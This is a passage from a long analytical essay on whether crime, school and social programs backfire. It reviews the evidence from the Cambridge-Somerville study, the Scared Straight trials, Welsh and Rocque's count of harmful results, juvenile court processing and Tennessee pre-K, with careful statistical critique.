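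McCord also published her combined measure three years after her first results, so she could have chosen what to include with those results in mind. The age limit for an early death affects the result.

### What the men's deaths add

Brandon Welsh, a criminologist at Northeastern, took over the study in 2015 and tried to find out whether the difference in early deaths had lasted. For *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (2019), Welsh, Zane and colleagues searched death registries, obituaries and genealogy websites. They found that 446 of the 506 men had died and 42 were alive, but they could not trace the other 18.

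Welsh and his colleagues traced both men in 235 pairs. In those pairs, 94% of the program group and 89% of the controls had died. The relative risk, which is the first share divided by the second, was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the harmful effect on mortality in middle age was not observable in old age.

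This result does not show that the program was harmless. Nearly everyone has died by age 90, whatever happened to them in childhood, so a relative risk of death measured that late will be close to 1. Since 89% of the controls had died, the relative risk could not have exceeded 1.12 even if every man in the program group had died.

A better measure is the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of men still alive at each age. Welsh and colleagues estimated it at 1.18, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. This means program men died at a rate about 18% higher than controls, but the data are compatible with anything from a rate 2% lower to one 41% higher. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so an 18% higher rate is like being about two years older, and the interval runs from a few months younger to about four years older. The result does not establish that the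 program shortened lives, but it is compatible with considerable harm and with at most a slight benefit.

The 18 missing men add to the uncertainty, since 13 of them were controls. If all 18 were still alive, 91% of the program group and 85% of the controls had died, a statistically significant difference. Given their age, most of the missing men had probably died. If all of them had, the gap shrinks to about three percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

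The newer data on early death weaken McCord's case. She had counted deaths before age 35. Welsh and his colleagues counted deaths before 40 and found 18 in the program group and 14 among the controls. The relative risk in the matched pairs was 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 2.43, which is far too wide to show whether the program raised or lowered the risk. They also found no significant difference at any five-year cutoff from 40 to 65. Longer follow-up can't change how many men died before 35, so the results differ mainly because of the age limit, and a finding that disappears when the limit moves by five years was never very secure. David Farrington and J. D. Hawkins, commenting on the mortality results, suggested that the earlier harmful effects may have been rather weak.

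The study should be counted as a possible backfire. The later estimates consistently lean in the controls' favor, so it is easier to argue that the program did harm than that it helped. But the controls had an advantage from the start, and its size is unknown.

### Did the summer camps do the damage?

McCord believed the harm was real and spent much of her later career trying to explain it. In 1978 she suggested four explanations. The boys may have absorbed values from their counselors that clashed with those at home, come to depend on help that then stopped, come to expect more from life than they got, or learned to see themselves as people who needed help. When she tested these explanations with the questionnaires, she found some support only for the one about disappointed expectations, since men who had been in the program were more likely to be unhappy with their jobs and marriages.

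Years later, McCord studied the program's summer camps. Counselors had worked with most boys one at a time, but at camp the boys spent long stretches together with little supervision. McCord and the psychologist Thomas Dishion suspected that the boys had encouraged one another's rule-breaking with attention and approval, a process called deviancy training. They and François Poulin compared the boys who had gone to camp with their matched controls and published the results in 1999.

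Boys who had gone to camp once did no worse than their matched controls. Gottfredson reports that boys who had gone more than once were more likely than their controls to have a bad outcome, by ten to one. This ratio must describe either odds or pairs in which only one of the two men had a bad outcome, because about a third of all controls turned out badly and ten times that share is impossible. The difference is still very large, and Welsh and colleagues write that the camps appeared to explain much of the harm.

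If that is right, the home visits and tutoring were harmless, if not useful, and an inessential part of the program caused the damage.

The analysis is weak because counselors chose which boys went to camp, after getting to know them, instead of assigning them at random. They might well have sent a boy back for a second summer because his home was unhappy or because he was already getting into trouble. His matched control had resembled him when the study began, but no counselor had later selected the control for the same reasons. Some of the 253 controls would surely have gone to camp twice if they had been in the program, and they would make a fair comparison, but nobody can tell which ones they were.

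Dishion and his colleagues checked for signs of such a bias. Before the program started, the selection committee predicted delinquency for 41% of the boys who later went to camp and 33% of those who never did, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they did not report the figure for the boys who went more than once, the only group with worse results. No one recorded what the boys talked about at camp, so the study contains no direct evidence of deviancy training there. McCord and several co-authors acknowledged in 2005 that the choice of campers might have biased the comparison "in an unknown way".

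The pattern would also be odd if the camps were the cause, because one summer of unsupervised company apparently did nothing while two or more did great harm. Such a threshold is possible, but we would also expect this pattern if counselors sent a broad mix of boys to camp once and only the more troubled ones again.

These doubts have not displaced the standard account. In *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, Welsh (2025) still reports harm in middle age and support for peer deviancy as its cause, based on the earlier follow-ups. He also calls for longer follow-ups. In 2022, Welsh and colleagues said they were collecting the men's lifetime criminal records, but no results seem to have appeared. When they do, the most useful number will be the share of all the men in each group who became repeat offenders. If the records allow it,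 the team could also trace the 72 pairs that left the study in 1942, which would show how much of the apparent harm came from dropping them.

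## How strong is the evidence that Scared Straight increases crime?

The other famous program that may have backfired is Scared Straight, which took American teenagers into prisons so that inmates could frighten them away from crime. The evidence against the Cambridge-Somerville program comes from one experiment, but researchers in several states tested prison visits separately, and nearly all their results suggest that the visits increased crime.

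### A few hours in prison

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison began meeting groups of young people who had broken the law or seemed likely to. The inmates aggressively described prison life for about three hours, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*).

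Other states ran their own versions. In Virginia, staff locked teenagers in a cell, 15 at a time, and inmates confronted them for two hours. In Texas, boys lived as inmates for 13 hours, which included a haircut and physical labor. Some programs were much gentler. Boys in an early Michigan program toured a reformatory, and inmates in Mississippi ran an educational session without threats.

The visits are based on deterrence theory, which holds that people avoid crime when they fear punishment. According to a later review, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), both the certainty and the severity of punishment matter in this theory. A prison visit mainly conveys severity, because it shows a teenager how bad prison is but doesn't make the police any more likely to catch him.

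A 1979 television documentary made the New Jersey program famous. It reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. The film won an Oscar, over 30 jurisdictions soon copied the program, and a House subcommittee held hearings on it. The visits were also cheap (a Maryland version cost less than a dollar per participant) and appealed to people who wanted to get tough on crime.

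The film had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell whether the visit had made any difference. In a later trial of the same program, 11% of the teenagers who did not visit the prison committed a new offense within six months. If half of those who offended did so in the first three months, about one in 18 of the teenagers had offended by then, which is almost exactly the film's result. However, the teenagers in the film may have been more troubled than those in the trial, many of whom had no record.

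### Nine trials

For their review, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013), Petrosino and his colleagues searched for trials that had assigned young people to a prison visit or to no program, either at random or by a similar method such as odd and even file numbers. They found nine, dating from 1967 to 1992, in eight American states. The 946 participants were nearly all boys, and their average age in each trial was between 15 and 17. The Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social programs, and Cochrane, its counterpart in medicine, both published the review.

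Seven of the trials reported what share of each group reoffended, according to official records. The table gives the results at the first follow-up, which came 3 to 15 months after the visit.

| Trial | Participants | Reoffended, program group | Reoffended, control group | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan reformatory tours, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 | 1.11–12.67 |
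| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 | 0.61–3.77 |
| Michigan JOLT, 1979 | 227 | Not given | Not given | 1.05 | 0.54–2.07 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 | 0.44–2.66 |
| Texas, 1981 | 79 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 | 0.57–3.83 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 81 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 | 1.65–18.02 |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 | 0.86–5.09 |

Of the seven trials, only the New Jersey trial and the 1967 Michigan trial individually found statistically significant harm. But all seven odds ratios are above 1, in the direction of harm. If prison visits made no difference, the chance of this happening would be about 1 in 128.

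Petrosino and colleagues combined the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. JOLT, the largest trial, gets about 22% of the weight, and New Jersey about 10%. The average odds ratio is 1.72, with a confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62, which is statistically significant even though most of the individual trials' results are not. This happens because chance errors partly cancel out across trials. The Illinois trial alone would have needed an odds ratio of about 2.5 to reach significance, but the seven trials together need only about 1.5.

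The average describes a typical program, because it comes from a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between programs. A rough calculation from the seven results suggests that the true odds ratio for another such program could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.5, so some prison visits may reduce crime.

An odds ratio of 1.72 is easy to misread as a risk ratio. *Scared Straight*, a page in the American program guide County Health Rankings, makes this mistake when it says that participants are about 1.7 times as likely as others to offend. If 30% of teenagers would reoffend without a visit, their odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.72 gives odds of 0.74, or a probability of about 42%. Participants are then 1.4 times as likely to reoffend, and the visits create about 12 more reoffenders for every 100 teenagers. The confidence interval for the odds ratio gives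 a range of 33% to 53% around the 42% estimate.

### How well does the result hold up?

The New Jersey trial, which found the most harm, is also the least trustworthy. Some of the agencies that referred teenagers to it did not follow the random assignment. The review gives conflicting counts, with eight of the 11 agencies assigning their cases correctly in the main text but six of the 11 breaking the rules in an appendix. Half of the program group had a prior record, compared with 40% of the controls, so the program group may have been more likely to offend from the start. Among the agencies that did follow the rules, 31% of the program group and 17% of the controls reoffended. The program still looks harmful in those cases, but the odds ratio drops from 5.45 to about 2.2.

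In JOLT, many of the teenagers assigned to the visit never showed up, and the researcher left them out of the analysis. Those who showed up may have differed from the controls in ways nobody measured.

Petrosino and colleagues repeated their calculation without these trials.

| Trials included | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.72 | 1.13–2.62 |
| Without New Jersey | 1.47 | 1.03–2.11 |
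| Without JOLT | 1.96 | 1.25–3.08 |
| Without either | 1.68 | 1.10–2.58 |

The estimate stays above 1 throughout, but without New Jersey it is barely significant. The usual formula also understates the uncertainty with so few trials. A standard correction (the Knapp–Hartung method) widens the main interval to about 1.01–2.94 and the interval without New Jersey to about 0.95–2.28, which includes 1.

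If the New Jersey trial is excluded, the result depends heavily on the 1967 Michigan trial. Excluding both lowers the odds ratio to about 1.35, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96. But there is little reason to discard the Michigan trial. It was the only one of the nine in which the reviewers judged that staff could not have tampered with the assignment, and the people who collected the records did not know which boys had gone on the tours. However, it had only 60 participants, and its very brief report includes no check of whether the two groups were alike beforehand.

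Petrosino and colleagues left two trials out of the average because the original reports lacked the necessary data. Neither trial found a significant effect on crime. In the Mississippi trial, participants averaged 1.32 offenses in the first year and controls averaged 1.25. The Kansas trial lost 40% of its 53 participants. Including these trials would probably have moved the average closer to no effect.

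The review also gives two odds ratios for its fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that every program has the same true effect. The odds ratio is 1.64 in a figure and 1.68 in the text. Recalculating from the seven trials gives 1.64. The difference is too small to matter, but it suggests some careless editing.

Corrections agencies in Michigan and California evaluated their own programs, which would have biased the results in the programs' favor, but they still reported bad results. The reviewers searched for government reports and dissertations, and five of the nine trials came from such sources, so journals' preference for striking findings can't explain much of the pattern. However, two of the reviewers had already concluded in a 2000 article that the programs were harmful. The reviewers acknowledge this and argue that their explicit methods limited its influence.

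Evaluators of an Oklahoma program argued that it is as simplistic to think a two-hour visit can cause bad behavior as to think it can miraculously prevent it. The visit's brevity is a fair reason to be skeptical of the largest estimates. The trials did not measure what the visits changed in the teenagers' lives, so they do not test the evaluators' objection directly.

### A second review finds no effect

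Van der Put and her colleagues at the University of Amsterdam reached a milder conclusion, finding no significant overall effect and calling for a more nuanced view of the programs. They included quasi-experiments, later follow-ups, and outcomes other than officially recorded crime, which gave them 13 studies with 1,536 participants.

Their overall figure, a benefit of 0.10 SD, combines crime with attitudes and other outcomes. The visits improved attitudes toward delinquency by 0.46 SD, but the effect on delinquency itself was –0.02 SD (interval –0.21 to 0.17), where a negative number means harm. An odds ratio of 1.72 is equivalent to about –0.30 SD, which is outside this interval. But an odds ratio of 1.3, which would raise reoffending from 30% to about 36%, is compatible with both reviews.

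Van der Put and colleagues also found better results in longer follow-ups. Delinquency was 0.27 SD worse in follow-ups of up to six months and 0.17 SD better in longer ones. Neither effect is statistically significant, but the difference between them is. The researchers suggest that the benefits may take time to appear.

The data behind this suggestion are poor. The seven most favorable long-term results come from two studies. One is the Virginia trial, which had lost 42% of its participants by nine months and 55% by twelve. At six months, before these losses, it found almost no difference in reoffending. The other study did not assign teenagers at random. The California trial followed nearly all its participants for a year, and those in the program did worse than the controls.

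The Amsterdam review therefore casts more doubt on how much prison visits increase offending than on whether they do. They probably do, but by less than an odds ratio of 1.72 implies. The evidence of harm is still stronger than it is for the Cambridge-Somerville program, because it could not result from a mistake in a single experiment.

### Why people praised it

In the Illinois trial, every participant, parent and teacher who answered a survey supported the program, and the inmates were enthusiastic too. The researchers still advised against continuing or expanding it.

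The families had no way to see the harm because they could not compare their children with the control group. In Illinois, 83% of the teenagers who visited a prison had no further contact with the police, compared with 88% of the control group, so most parents saw their child stay out of trouble after the visit. In Kansas and Mississippi, both groups improved over time, which would have made almost any program look good to the people in it.

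Some of the praise may reflect a real change in attitudes. In California, participants scored better than the controls on all eight attitude measures, yet 81% were arrested within a year. In Texas, teenagers who had spent the day in prison reported less offending than the controls, but court records showed more. Neither difference was statistically significant, but an evaluation based only on the teenagers' own reports would have made the program look favorable.

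The inmates valued the visits because they could do something useful by warning young people off the path they had taken. Petrosino and colleagues accept that the visits may help inmates, but object to helping them in a way that harms teenagers and future crime victims. They suggest that inmates could tutor one another or make toys for children in hospitals instead.

### What happened to the programs

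Prison visits continued after the trials. After the bad results in California, officials stopped the evaluation but kept the program. In 1999 a follow-up film reported that 10 of 12 new participants had stayed out of trouble for three months, again without a comparison group. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to offer prison tours to students at risk of crime, more than 20 years after researchers there had advised against them.

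Arnold Shapiro, the producer of the original film, later created *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became the highest-rated show in A&E's history. Justice Department officials publicly criticized the series in 2011. Five years later, Prison Legal News' *Scared Straight Programs Are Counterproductive* reported that many similar programs still existed across the country, partly because of the show.

Shapiro objects that the trials are out of date because the programs have changed. Petrosino and colleagues reply that results did not improve between the earliest trial in their average and the latest. But those trials ended in 1983, so they can't show what a modern program does. Neither review found a trial more recent than 1992. A new trial would settle the matter, but the reviewers doubt that a government agency would pay to test something that most experts consider useless or harmful.

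Official advice is now against the visits. In *Five Things About Juvenile Delinquency Intervention and Treatment*, the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes the programs as possibly ineffective and potentially harmful. In Britain, the Youth Endowment Fund's *Prison awareness programmes* advises funders not to support programs that take children into prisons or simulate prison conditions. It says these programs can improve attitudes to offending, but this does not seem to reduce offending.

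In the Netherlands, a version in which former prisoners visit schools has become more popular. Van der Put and her colleagues looked for studies of its effects and found none.

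## How often do crime prevention programs increase crime?

Criminologists often discuss the Cambridge-Somerville program and Scared Straight because both seem to have done harm. Cases chosen for that reason can't show how common harm is. Estimating that requires gathering a large set of evaluations, whatever their results, and counting how many found harm.

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) provides probably the most direct count so far. Of the 645 results it examined from programs meant to keep individuals from offending, 22 (3.4%) showed a significant increase in crime.

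### How they counted

Welsh and Rocque took their evaluations from systematic reviews, in which researchers set standards in advance and then look for every study that meets them, including dissertations and government reports. The Campbell Collaboration, which also published the Scared Straight review, had 34 reviews on crime and justice at the time, and 15 of them were suitable. Those 15 covered 574 studies, each with a comparison group and a measure of crime. Some studies reported more than one result, so there were 645 results in total.

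Welsh and Rocque counted a result as harmful if people in the program did significantly worse on crime than the comparison group. They used a summary measure, such as total offenses, where a study had one, and took the latest follow-up. These rules give each study fewer chances to show harm by accident. In an experiment with disruptive boys in Montreal, for example, mothers rated the boys in the program as more delinquent three years after it ended, but the teachers' ratings and the boys' own reports showed no harm. Much later follow-ups found no harm either, so the study is not among the 22.

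The Cambridge-Somerville study is not among them because none of the 15 reviews included it. Welsh and Rocque decided against adding it afterwards. That was sensible, because adding a famous failure without also looking for missing successes would have biased the count. The study might not have raised the total anyway. At McCord's follow-up in the 1970s, equal numbers of men in the two groups had a criminal conviction, so the study would probably have been a null result on a summary measure of crime.

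### Results by type of program

In the table, "desirable" means significantly less crime. Second responders are teams, usually including a police officer, who visit a home after a report of domestic violence or other abuse.

| Type of program | Studies | Results | Desirable | Null | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-behavioral therapy for offenders | 57 | 57 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Early family and parent training | 55 | 55 | 21 | 34 | 0 |
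| Drug substitution, such as methadone | 45 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Self-control programs | 28 | 31 | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Programs for serious juvenile offenders | 17 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Noncustodial employment programs | 8 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Anti-bullying programs in schools | 53 | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 |
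| Noncustodial sentences instead of custody | 23 | 27 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Court-ordered domestic violence programs | 10 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Boot camps | 32 | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Second responders | 10 | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Scared Straight | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **574** | **645** | **232** | **391** | **22** |

Of the results, 36.0% were desirable, 60.6% were null and 3.4% were harmful. One of 26 studies had a harmful result. Chance alone would produce some harmful results even if no program did any damage.

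Most results were null, as Rossi would have predicted, but more than a third were favorable. Stevenson found a success rate of only 24% in her survey of crime program trials, perhaps because she counted only randomized ones.

The harmful results were concentrated in a few types of program. Scared Straight, second responders, boot camps and court-ordered domestic violence programs supplied 76 of the 645 results, and ten of those 76 were harmful while six were desirable. Among the other 569 results, 12 were harmful and 226 desirable. Picking out the four worst types after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but the risk of harm seems to depend heavily on the kind of program. Drug courts had 71 desirable results and five harmful ones, while boot camps, which put offenders through military-style discipline and exercise, had four desirable and five harmful.

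A type of program may not be safe even if no study of it has found harm. None of the 20 mentoring studies found significant harm, but even if one in ten mentoring studies did on average, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing none in 20.

### A closer look at the 22

Nineteen of the 22 studies that found harm were quasi-experiments, including all those on boot camps, drug courts and drug treatment in prison. Some of the apparent harm may therefore reflect who entered the programs, such as people with severe addictions, rather than the programs' effects. Welsh and Rocque thought the studies were rigorous enough to make this kind of error unlikely, but that seems too confident for studies without random assignment.

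Only three of the 22 used random assignment. Two were Scared Straight trials, including the flawed one in New Jersey, and the third tested a program against bullying and sexual harassment in Texas elementary schools. Weak comparisons can also hide harm. Welsh and Rocque do not break down all 574 studies by design, so readers can't tell from their figures whether harm is rarer in randomized trials.

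Fifteen of the 22 were unpublished dissertations or government reports, so a count limited to published work would have included only seven. Welsh and Rocque see this as support for McCord's complaint that harmful results are seldom published. To draw that conclusion, they would also need to know what share of all 574 studies was unpublished, and it could easily be just as high. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010), a Campbell review of trials in juvenile courts, found that 18 of 29 trials were unpublished, or 62%, compared with 68% of the harmful studies. None of these counts include evaluations that were never written up.

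Welsh and Rocque obtained the original reports for 20 of the 22 studies, and ten of these also gave null or positive results on other outcomes. When the other outcomes are also measures of crime, mixed results suggest that the harmful one may be due to chance or to how crime was measured. Measurement probably explains the result for second responders. A visit may encourage victims to call the police the next time, so recorded incidents could rise while violence stays the same. Welsh and Rocque warn against treating one harmful result as proof of a harmful program.

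In some studies of juvenile boot camps, the comparison group got drug counseling and basic schooling, while juveniles in the camps spent more time on physical activities. Those camps may have been worse than the alternative without increasing crime.

A statistically significant effect can be small. The 22 studies range from a Minnesota drug court with 32 people to an Illinois drug treatment program with 8,399. Suppose each study had two groups of equal size and 40% of the comparison group reoffended. Harm would be statistically significant in the Minnesota study only if the program group's reoffending rate were about 34 percentage points higher, but in the Illinois study a difference of about two points would be enough.

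### Prisons and courts as programs

In the table's row comparing custody with noncustodial sentences, such as probation, Welsh and Rocque treat the noncustodial sentence as the program. The 11 desirable results in that row therefore mean that people sent into custody went on to commit significantly more crime than people who were not. Anyone who regards prison as the program, and preventing reoffending as one of its aims, would count those 11 results as harmful, which would change the count noticeably. Judges tend to lock up the offenders who seem most likely to reoffend, so much of the difference in reoffending may come from differences that existed before sentencing.

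The same problem arises with juvenile courts. Welsh and Rocque left out the review by Petrosino and colleagues, apparently because it contained too little detail about what the courts did with the young people. The review covers 29 trials with 7,304 participants aged 17 or younger. Most of the trials randomly assigned young offenders to formal processing or diversion, and a few used a similar method, such as taking alternate cases. Some of those diverted were sent to services such as family counseling, and others were simply released. Researchers had mostly designed these trials to test diversion, but Petrosino and colleagues treated formal processing as the intervention.

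Twenty-seven of the trials reported how many young people in each group reoffended. At the longest follow-up, which averaged about a year, the court group reoffended more, by 0.15 SD (confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.27). If 30% of diverted teenagers reoffended, an effect of this size would mean that about 36% of those who went to court did. Seven of the 27 trials found significant harm, 19 found no significant effect, and one, in Australia, found a significant benefit. Drug courts, by contrast, have a beneficial effect on average, though a few studies found harm.

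Police may watch teenagers with a court record more closely, which would increase their recorded offenses without any change in behavior. Five trials checked for this using self-reported offending. The court group again did worse, by about 0.15 SD, but with so few trials the difference was not statistically significant.

Court processing shows little sign of harm when compared with release without services. At the first follow-up, it did 0.16 SD worse than diversion with services but only 0.04 SD worse than diversion without them, and neither difference was significant. The comparison without services is the fairer test for a backfire. In the other trials, courts may look bad because the services helped.

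The results also seem to depend on who ran the trials. A group at Michigan State University, which had helped develop a diversion program, ran 12 of the 29 trials. In other researchers' trials, the court group did only 0.03 SD worse at the first follow-up. Petrosino and his colleagues conclude that processing "appears to increase delinquency", which is stronger than these comparisons justify. Their advice that jurisdictions should review their policies is better supported, because formal processing costs more than release and there is no sign that it reduces crime.

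Formal processing in juvenile court is so common that even a small harmful effect would produce many more reoffenders. American juvenile courts handled nearly 1.7 million delinquency cases in 2005 and formally processed almost 60% of them. If processing raised reoffending by one percentage point, there would be about 10,000 more reoffenders a year. By comparison, the 22 studies that found harmful effects in Welsh and Rocque's count had about 25,000 participants in total, including the comparison groups. A tally that gives every study equal weight can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm programs do.

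Counting the 27 court trials, with prison treated as the program, would raise the share of harmful results from 3.4% to 5.7% (38 of 672), with about 11 null results for each harmful one. Welsh and Rocque also left out ten reviews of programs that target places, such as city centers and housing projects, instead of individuals. Including those reviews would probably lower the share. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), which examines 17 reviews of such strategies, finds that the large majority reduce crime without shifting much of it to nearby areas.

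### Police stops

Some practices seem to reduce crime in an area while harming the people they single out. *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) combined 40 studies of police stopping pedestrians. Crime was 13% lower in areas with these stops than in comparison areas, and it also fell in the surrounding streets. But people who had been stopped reported 0.30 standard deviations more offending than people who had not. They also had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem and 36% higher odds of a physical one.

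Officers choose whom to stop, so some of these people were probably already committing more offenses. The reviewers judged many of the studies to be at moderate to high risk of bias, but the more rigorous studies did not give significantly different results.

Police stops would count as harmful in a review of effects on individuals, like Welsh and Rocque's, but as successful in a review of effects on places. Departments use stops to reduce crime in an area, and by that standard stops have not backfired. The harm to the people stopped is a side effect, though possibly a serious one. Petersen and colleagues find it hard to recommend stops when other tactics, such as concentrating police on small high-crime areas, generally reduce crime more, often without these harms.

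### Newer figures

Nobody seems to have repeated Welsh and Rocque's count across so many types of program. In *Interventionitis in the Criminal Justice System*, Stevens, Schreeche-Powell and colleagues (2025) list harm caused by the intervention itself as a typical feature of policies that treat deep-rooted problems with limited interventions. Their argument rests on three English cases, which can't show how typical such harm is.

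*Understanding Adverse Effects in Gang-Focused Interventions* found a much higher rate of harm among gang programs, with significant adverse effects in 8 of 41 controlled evaluations (20%). With so few evaluations, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. According to the chapter, determining whether these programs harmed anyone requires careful investigation. The test for harm was also looser than Welsh and Rocque's if a single bad outcome was enough to count an evaluation as harmful. Still, a high rate would fit the pattern in their table, where harm is most common among programs that seldom help. In an earlier review described in *Psychosocial Interventions Preventing Gang Related Crime Among Young People* (2025), only one of the six gang prevention programs identified had significant effects.

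The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website has about 800 ratings, according to *I scraped the Crime solutions site* (Wheeler, 2025). Wheeler copied them all after the department cut the project's funding. For most of the site's history, reviewers gave each program a single grade. The National Institute of Justice, which runs the site, defined "ineffective" as strong evidence that a program had no effects or harmful ones, so the older grades don't show which ineffective programs backfired and which had no effect.

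The grades are not a reliable count of null results either. The Trace (2021), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that the site had evaluated 630 programs and rated 91 "effective" and a little over 150 "no effects". Researchers complained that programs with mixed results were being rated "no effects", including a Chicago summer jobs program whose trial had found 43% fewer arrests for violent crime. Programs with inconclusive evidence received no grade.

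In 2025 CrimeSolutions began rating programs separately for each outcome, and its current scale has a "negative effects" category. Among the first 25 programs listed with the new ratings in March 2026, 13 were ineffective on at least one outcome and one had negative effects. The sample is small and arbitrary, though the proportions are not far from Welsh and Rocque's. The program with negative effects equipped Australian police with body cameras, which the site rates as harmful for two of their goals, reducing the use of force and complaints against officers. The site credits body cameras in Boston with reducing both.

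## How often do school, health, job and aid programs backfire?

The best count from education is in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019), which covers 141 large randomized trials of programs meant to raise school achievement. Pupils in the program did significantly better in 32 trials (23%) and significantly worse in four (3%). The other 105 (74%) found no significant difference. The share showing harm is almost the same as in Welsh and Rocque's count of crime prevention programs, where 3.4% of results showed significant harm.

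Evidence from other fields is less complete. Much of it is reported as averages, and we can't tell from an average how many programs did harm, so individual cases matter more.

### Four harmful results in 141 school trials

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, commissioned 82 of the 141 trials, and the National Center for Education Evaluation, part of the US Education Department, commissioned the other 59. Together the trials covered 1.2 million pupils. Both funders make researchers register their analysis in advance and publish every result, so no failures are missing from the count. Every trial was randomized, whereas 19 of the 22 studies that found harm in Welsh and Rocque's count were quasi-experiments.

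Even so, all four harmful results could be flukes. If none of the 141 programs had any effect, chance would produce three or four significantly negative results. Chance can't explain the 32 positive results, so some of the programs clearly work, and the expected number of flukes is somewhat lower. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with an underlying rate of significant harm from 1% to 7%.

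The size of the estimates is more reassuring. They ranged from –0.16 SD at worst to 0.74 SD at best, and averaged 0.06 SD. The most extreme results in both directions tended to come from smaller trials, where chance has more influence. Fifty trials had an estimate of zero or below, but 46 of those were too close to zero to count as significant harm.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also checked whether each trial's data fit better with a program that helps or with one that does nothing. The data fit a benefit better in 23% of trials and no effect better in 38%, and were too weak to distinguish between the two in the remaining 40%. A harmful program would usually be counted in that 38% too, because the only alternative to no effect they considered was a benefit.

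Their count ended in June 2018 and covered only academic outcomes, so it misses later cases such as Achievement for All, a British school improvement program whose trial found adverse effects on academic progress.

Newer reviews of the English trials do not give a better count of harm. In *Review of EEF Projects*, Demack, Maxwell and colleagues (2021) examined the first 82 EEF trials, which largely overlap with the earlier set, and classed 40 of them (49%) as showing a positive impact. They required at least half of a trial's main estimates to exceed 0.05 SD, whether or not chance could explain them. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, who used the stricter test of statistical significance, had found benefits in only 18% of EEF trials. The 51% of trials that Demack and colleagues did not class as positive combine null and harmful results.

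They also found that the average effect fell from 0.08 SD in trials published in 2014 to 0.04 SD in 2018. The three trials from January 2019 averaged –0.02 SD, but three trials are too few to show that programs had started to do harm.

Sims, Anders and colleagues followed EEF trials up to 2025 in *Experimental education research* and found no appreciable improvement in precision, so the newer trials are no better at detecting small effects. This matters because the EEF has tested much of what English schools do. Nevill reported in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that its evaluations had involved more than half the schools in England.

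Sims and colleagues suggest judging programs that are already widespread with more quasi-experiments, which can draw on far larger samples. When researchers compared such studies with randomized trials of the same English school programs, the typical error from non-random selection was only 0.01 to 0.03 SD. That would hardly matter for a program that set pupils back by 0.2 SD, but an error of 0.03 SD could make some mildly helpful programs look harmful, because the average school program has an effect of about 0.04 SD once larger trials get more weight.

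The EEF's Nuffield Early Language Intervention, which gives young children extra help with spoken language, shows how misleading a search for harm can be. In an early trial, estimates for poor children in the 30-week version were about –1 SD, far worse than the lowest overall result in any of the 141 trials. Demack and colleagues call these estimates statistically significant, but they also quote the original evaluators, who called them insignificant and doubted their accuracy. According to Sims and colleagues, the program is now one of only two EEF programs to have shown consistent benefits.

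### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

The best-documented backfire in education comes from Tennessee's free pre-kindergarten program for four-year-olds from low-income families. Each class has a licensed teacher, no more than 20 children, and at least five and a half hours of instruction a day. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places and offered the places at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants through sixth grade in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*.

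Children who attended the program finished the year well ahead of those who didn't on tests of early skills, especially literacy. By the end of kindergarten the others had mostly caught up. By third grade, children who had been offered a place scored significantly lower in math and science than those who hadn't, and by sixth grade they were behind in every subject tested.

| Outcome by sixth grade | Offered a place | Not offered | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of attending |
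|---|---|---|---|---|
| English score | 321.2 | 325.0 | –0.13 SD | –0.24 SD |
| Math score | 317.1 | 323.6 | –0.18 SD | –0.33 SD |
| Science score | 750.4 | 755.6 | –0.13 SD | –0.25 SD |
| Broke a school rule | 23.1% | 18.5% | +4.7 points | +8.8 points |
| Committed a major offense | 13.7% | 10.9% | +2.8 points | +5.2 points |
| In special education | 11.7% | 8.4% | +3.3 points | +6.2 points |
| At the expected grade level | 87.2% | 88.1% | –0.8 points (not significant) | –1.6 points (not significant) |

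The last two columns differ because 87% of the 1,852 children with an offer attended, but so did 34% of the 1,138 children without one. The offer raised attendance by only about 53 percentage points. If the offer affected children only by getting them into pre-K, the effect of attending is the effect of the offer divided by 0.53, or nearly twice as large. An effect of –0.33 SD would move a child from the middle of the group in math to about the 37th percentile.

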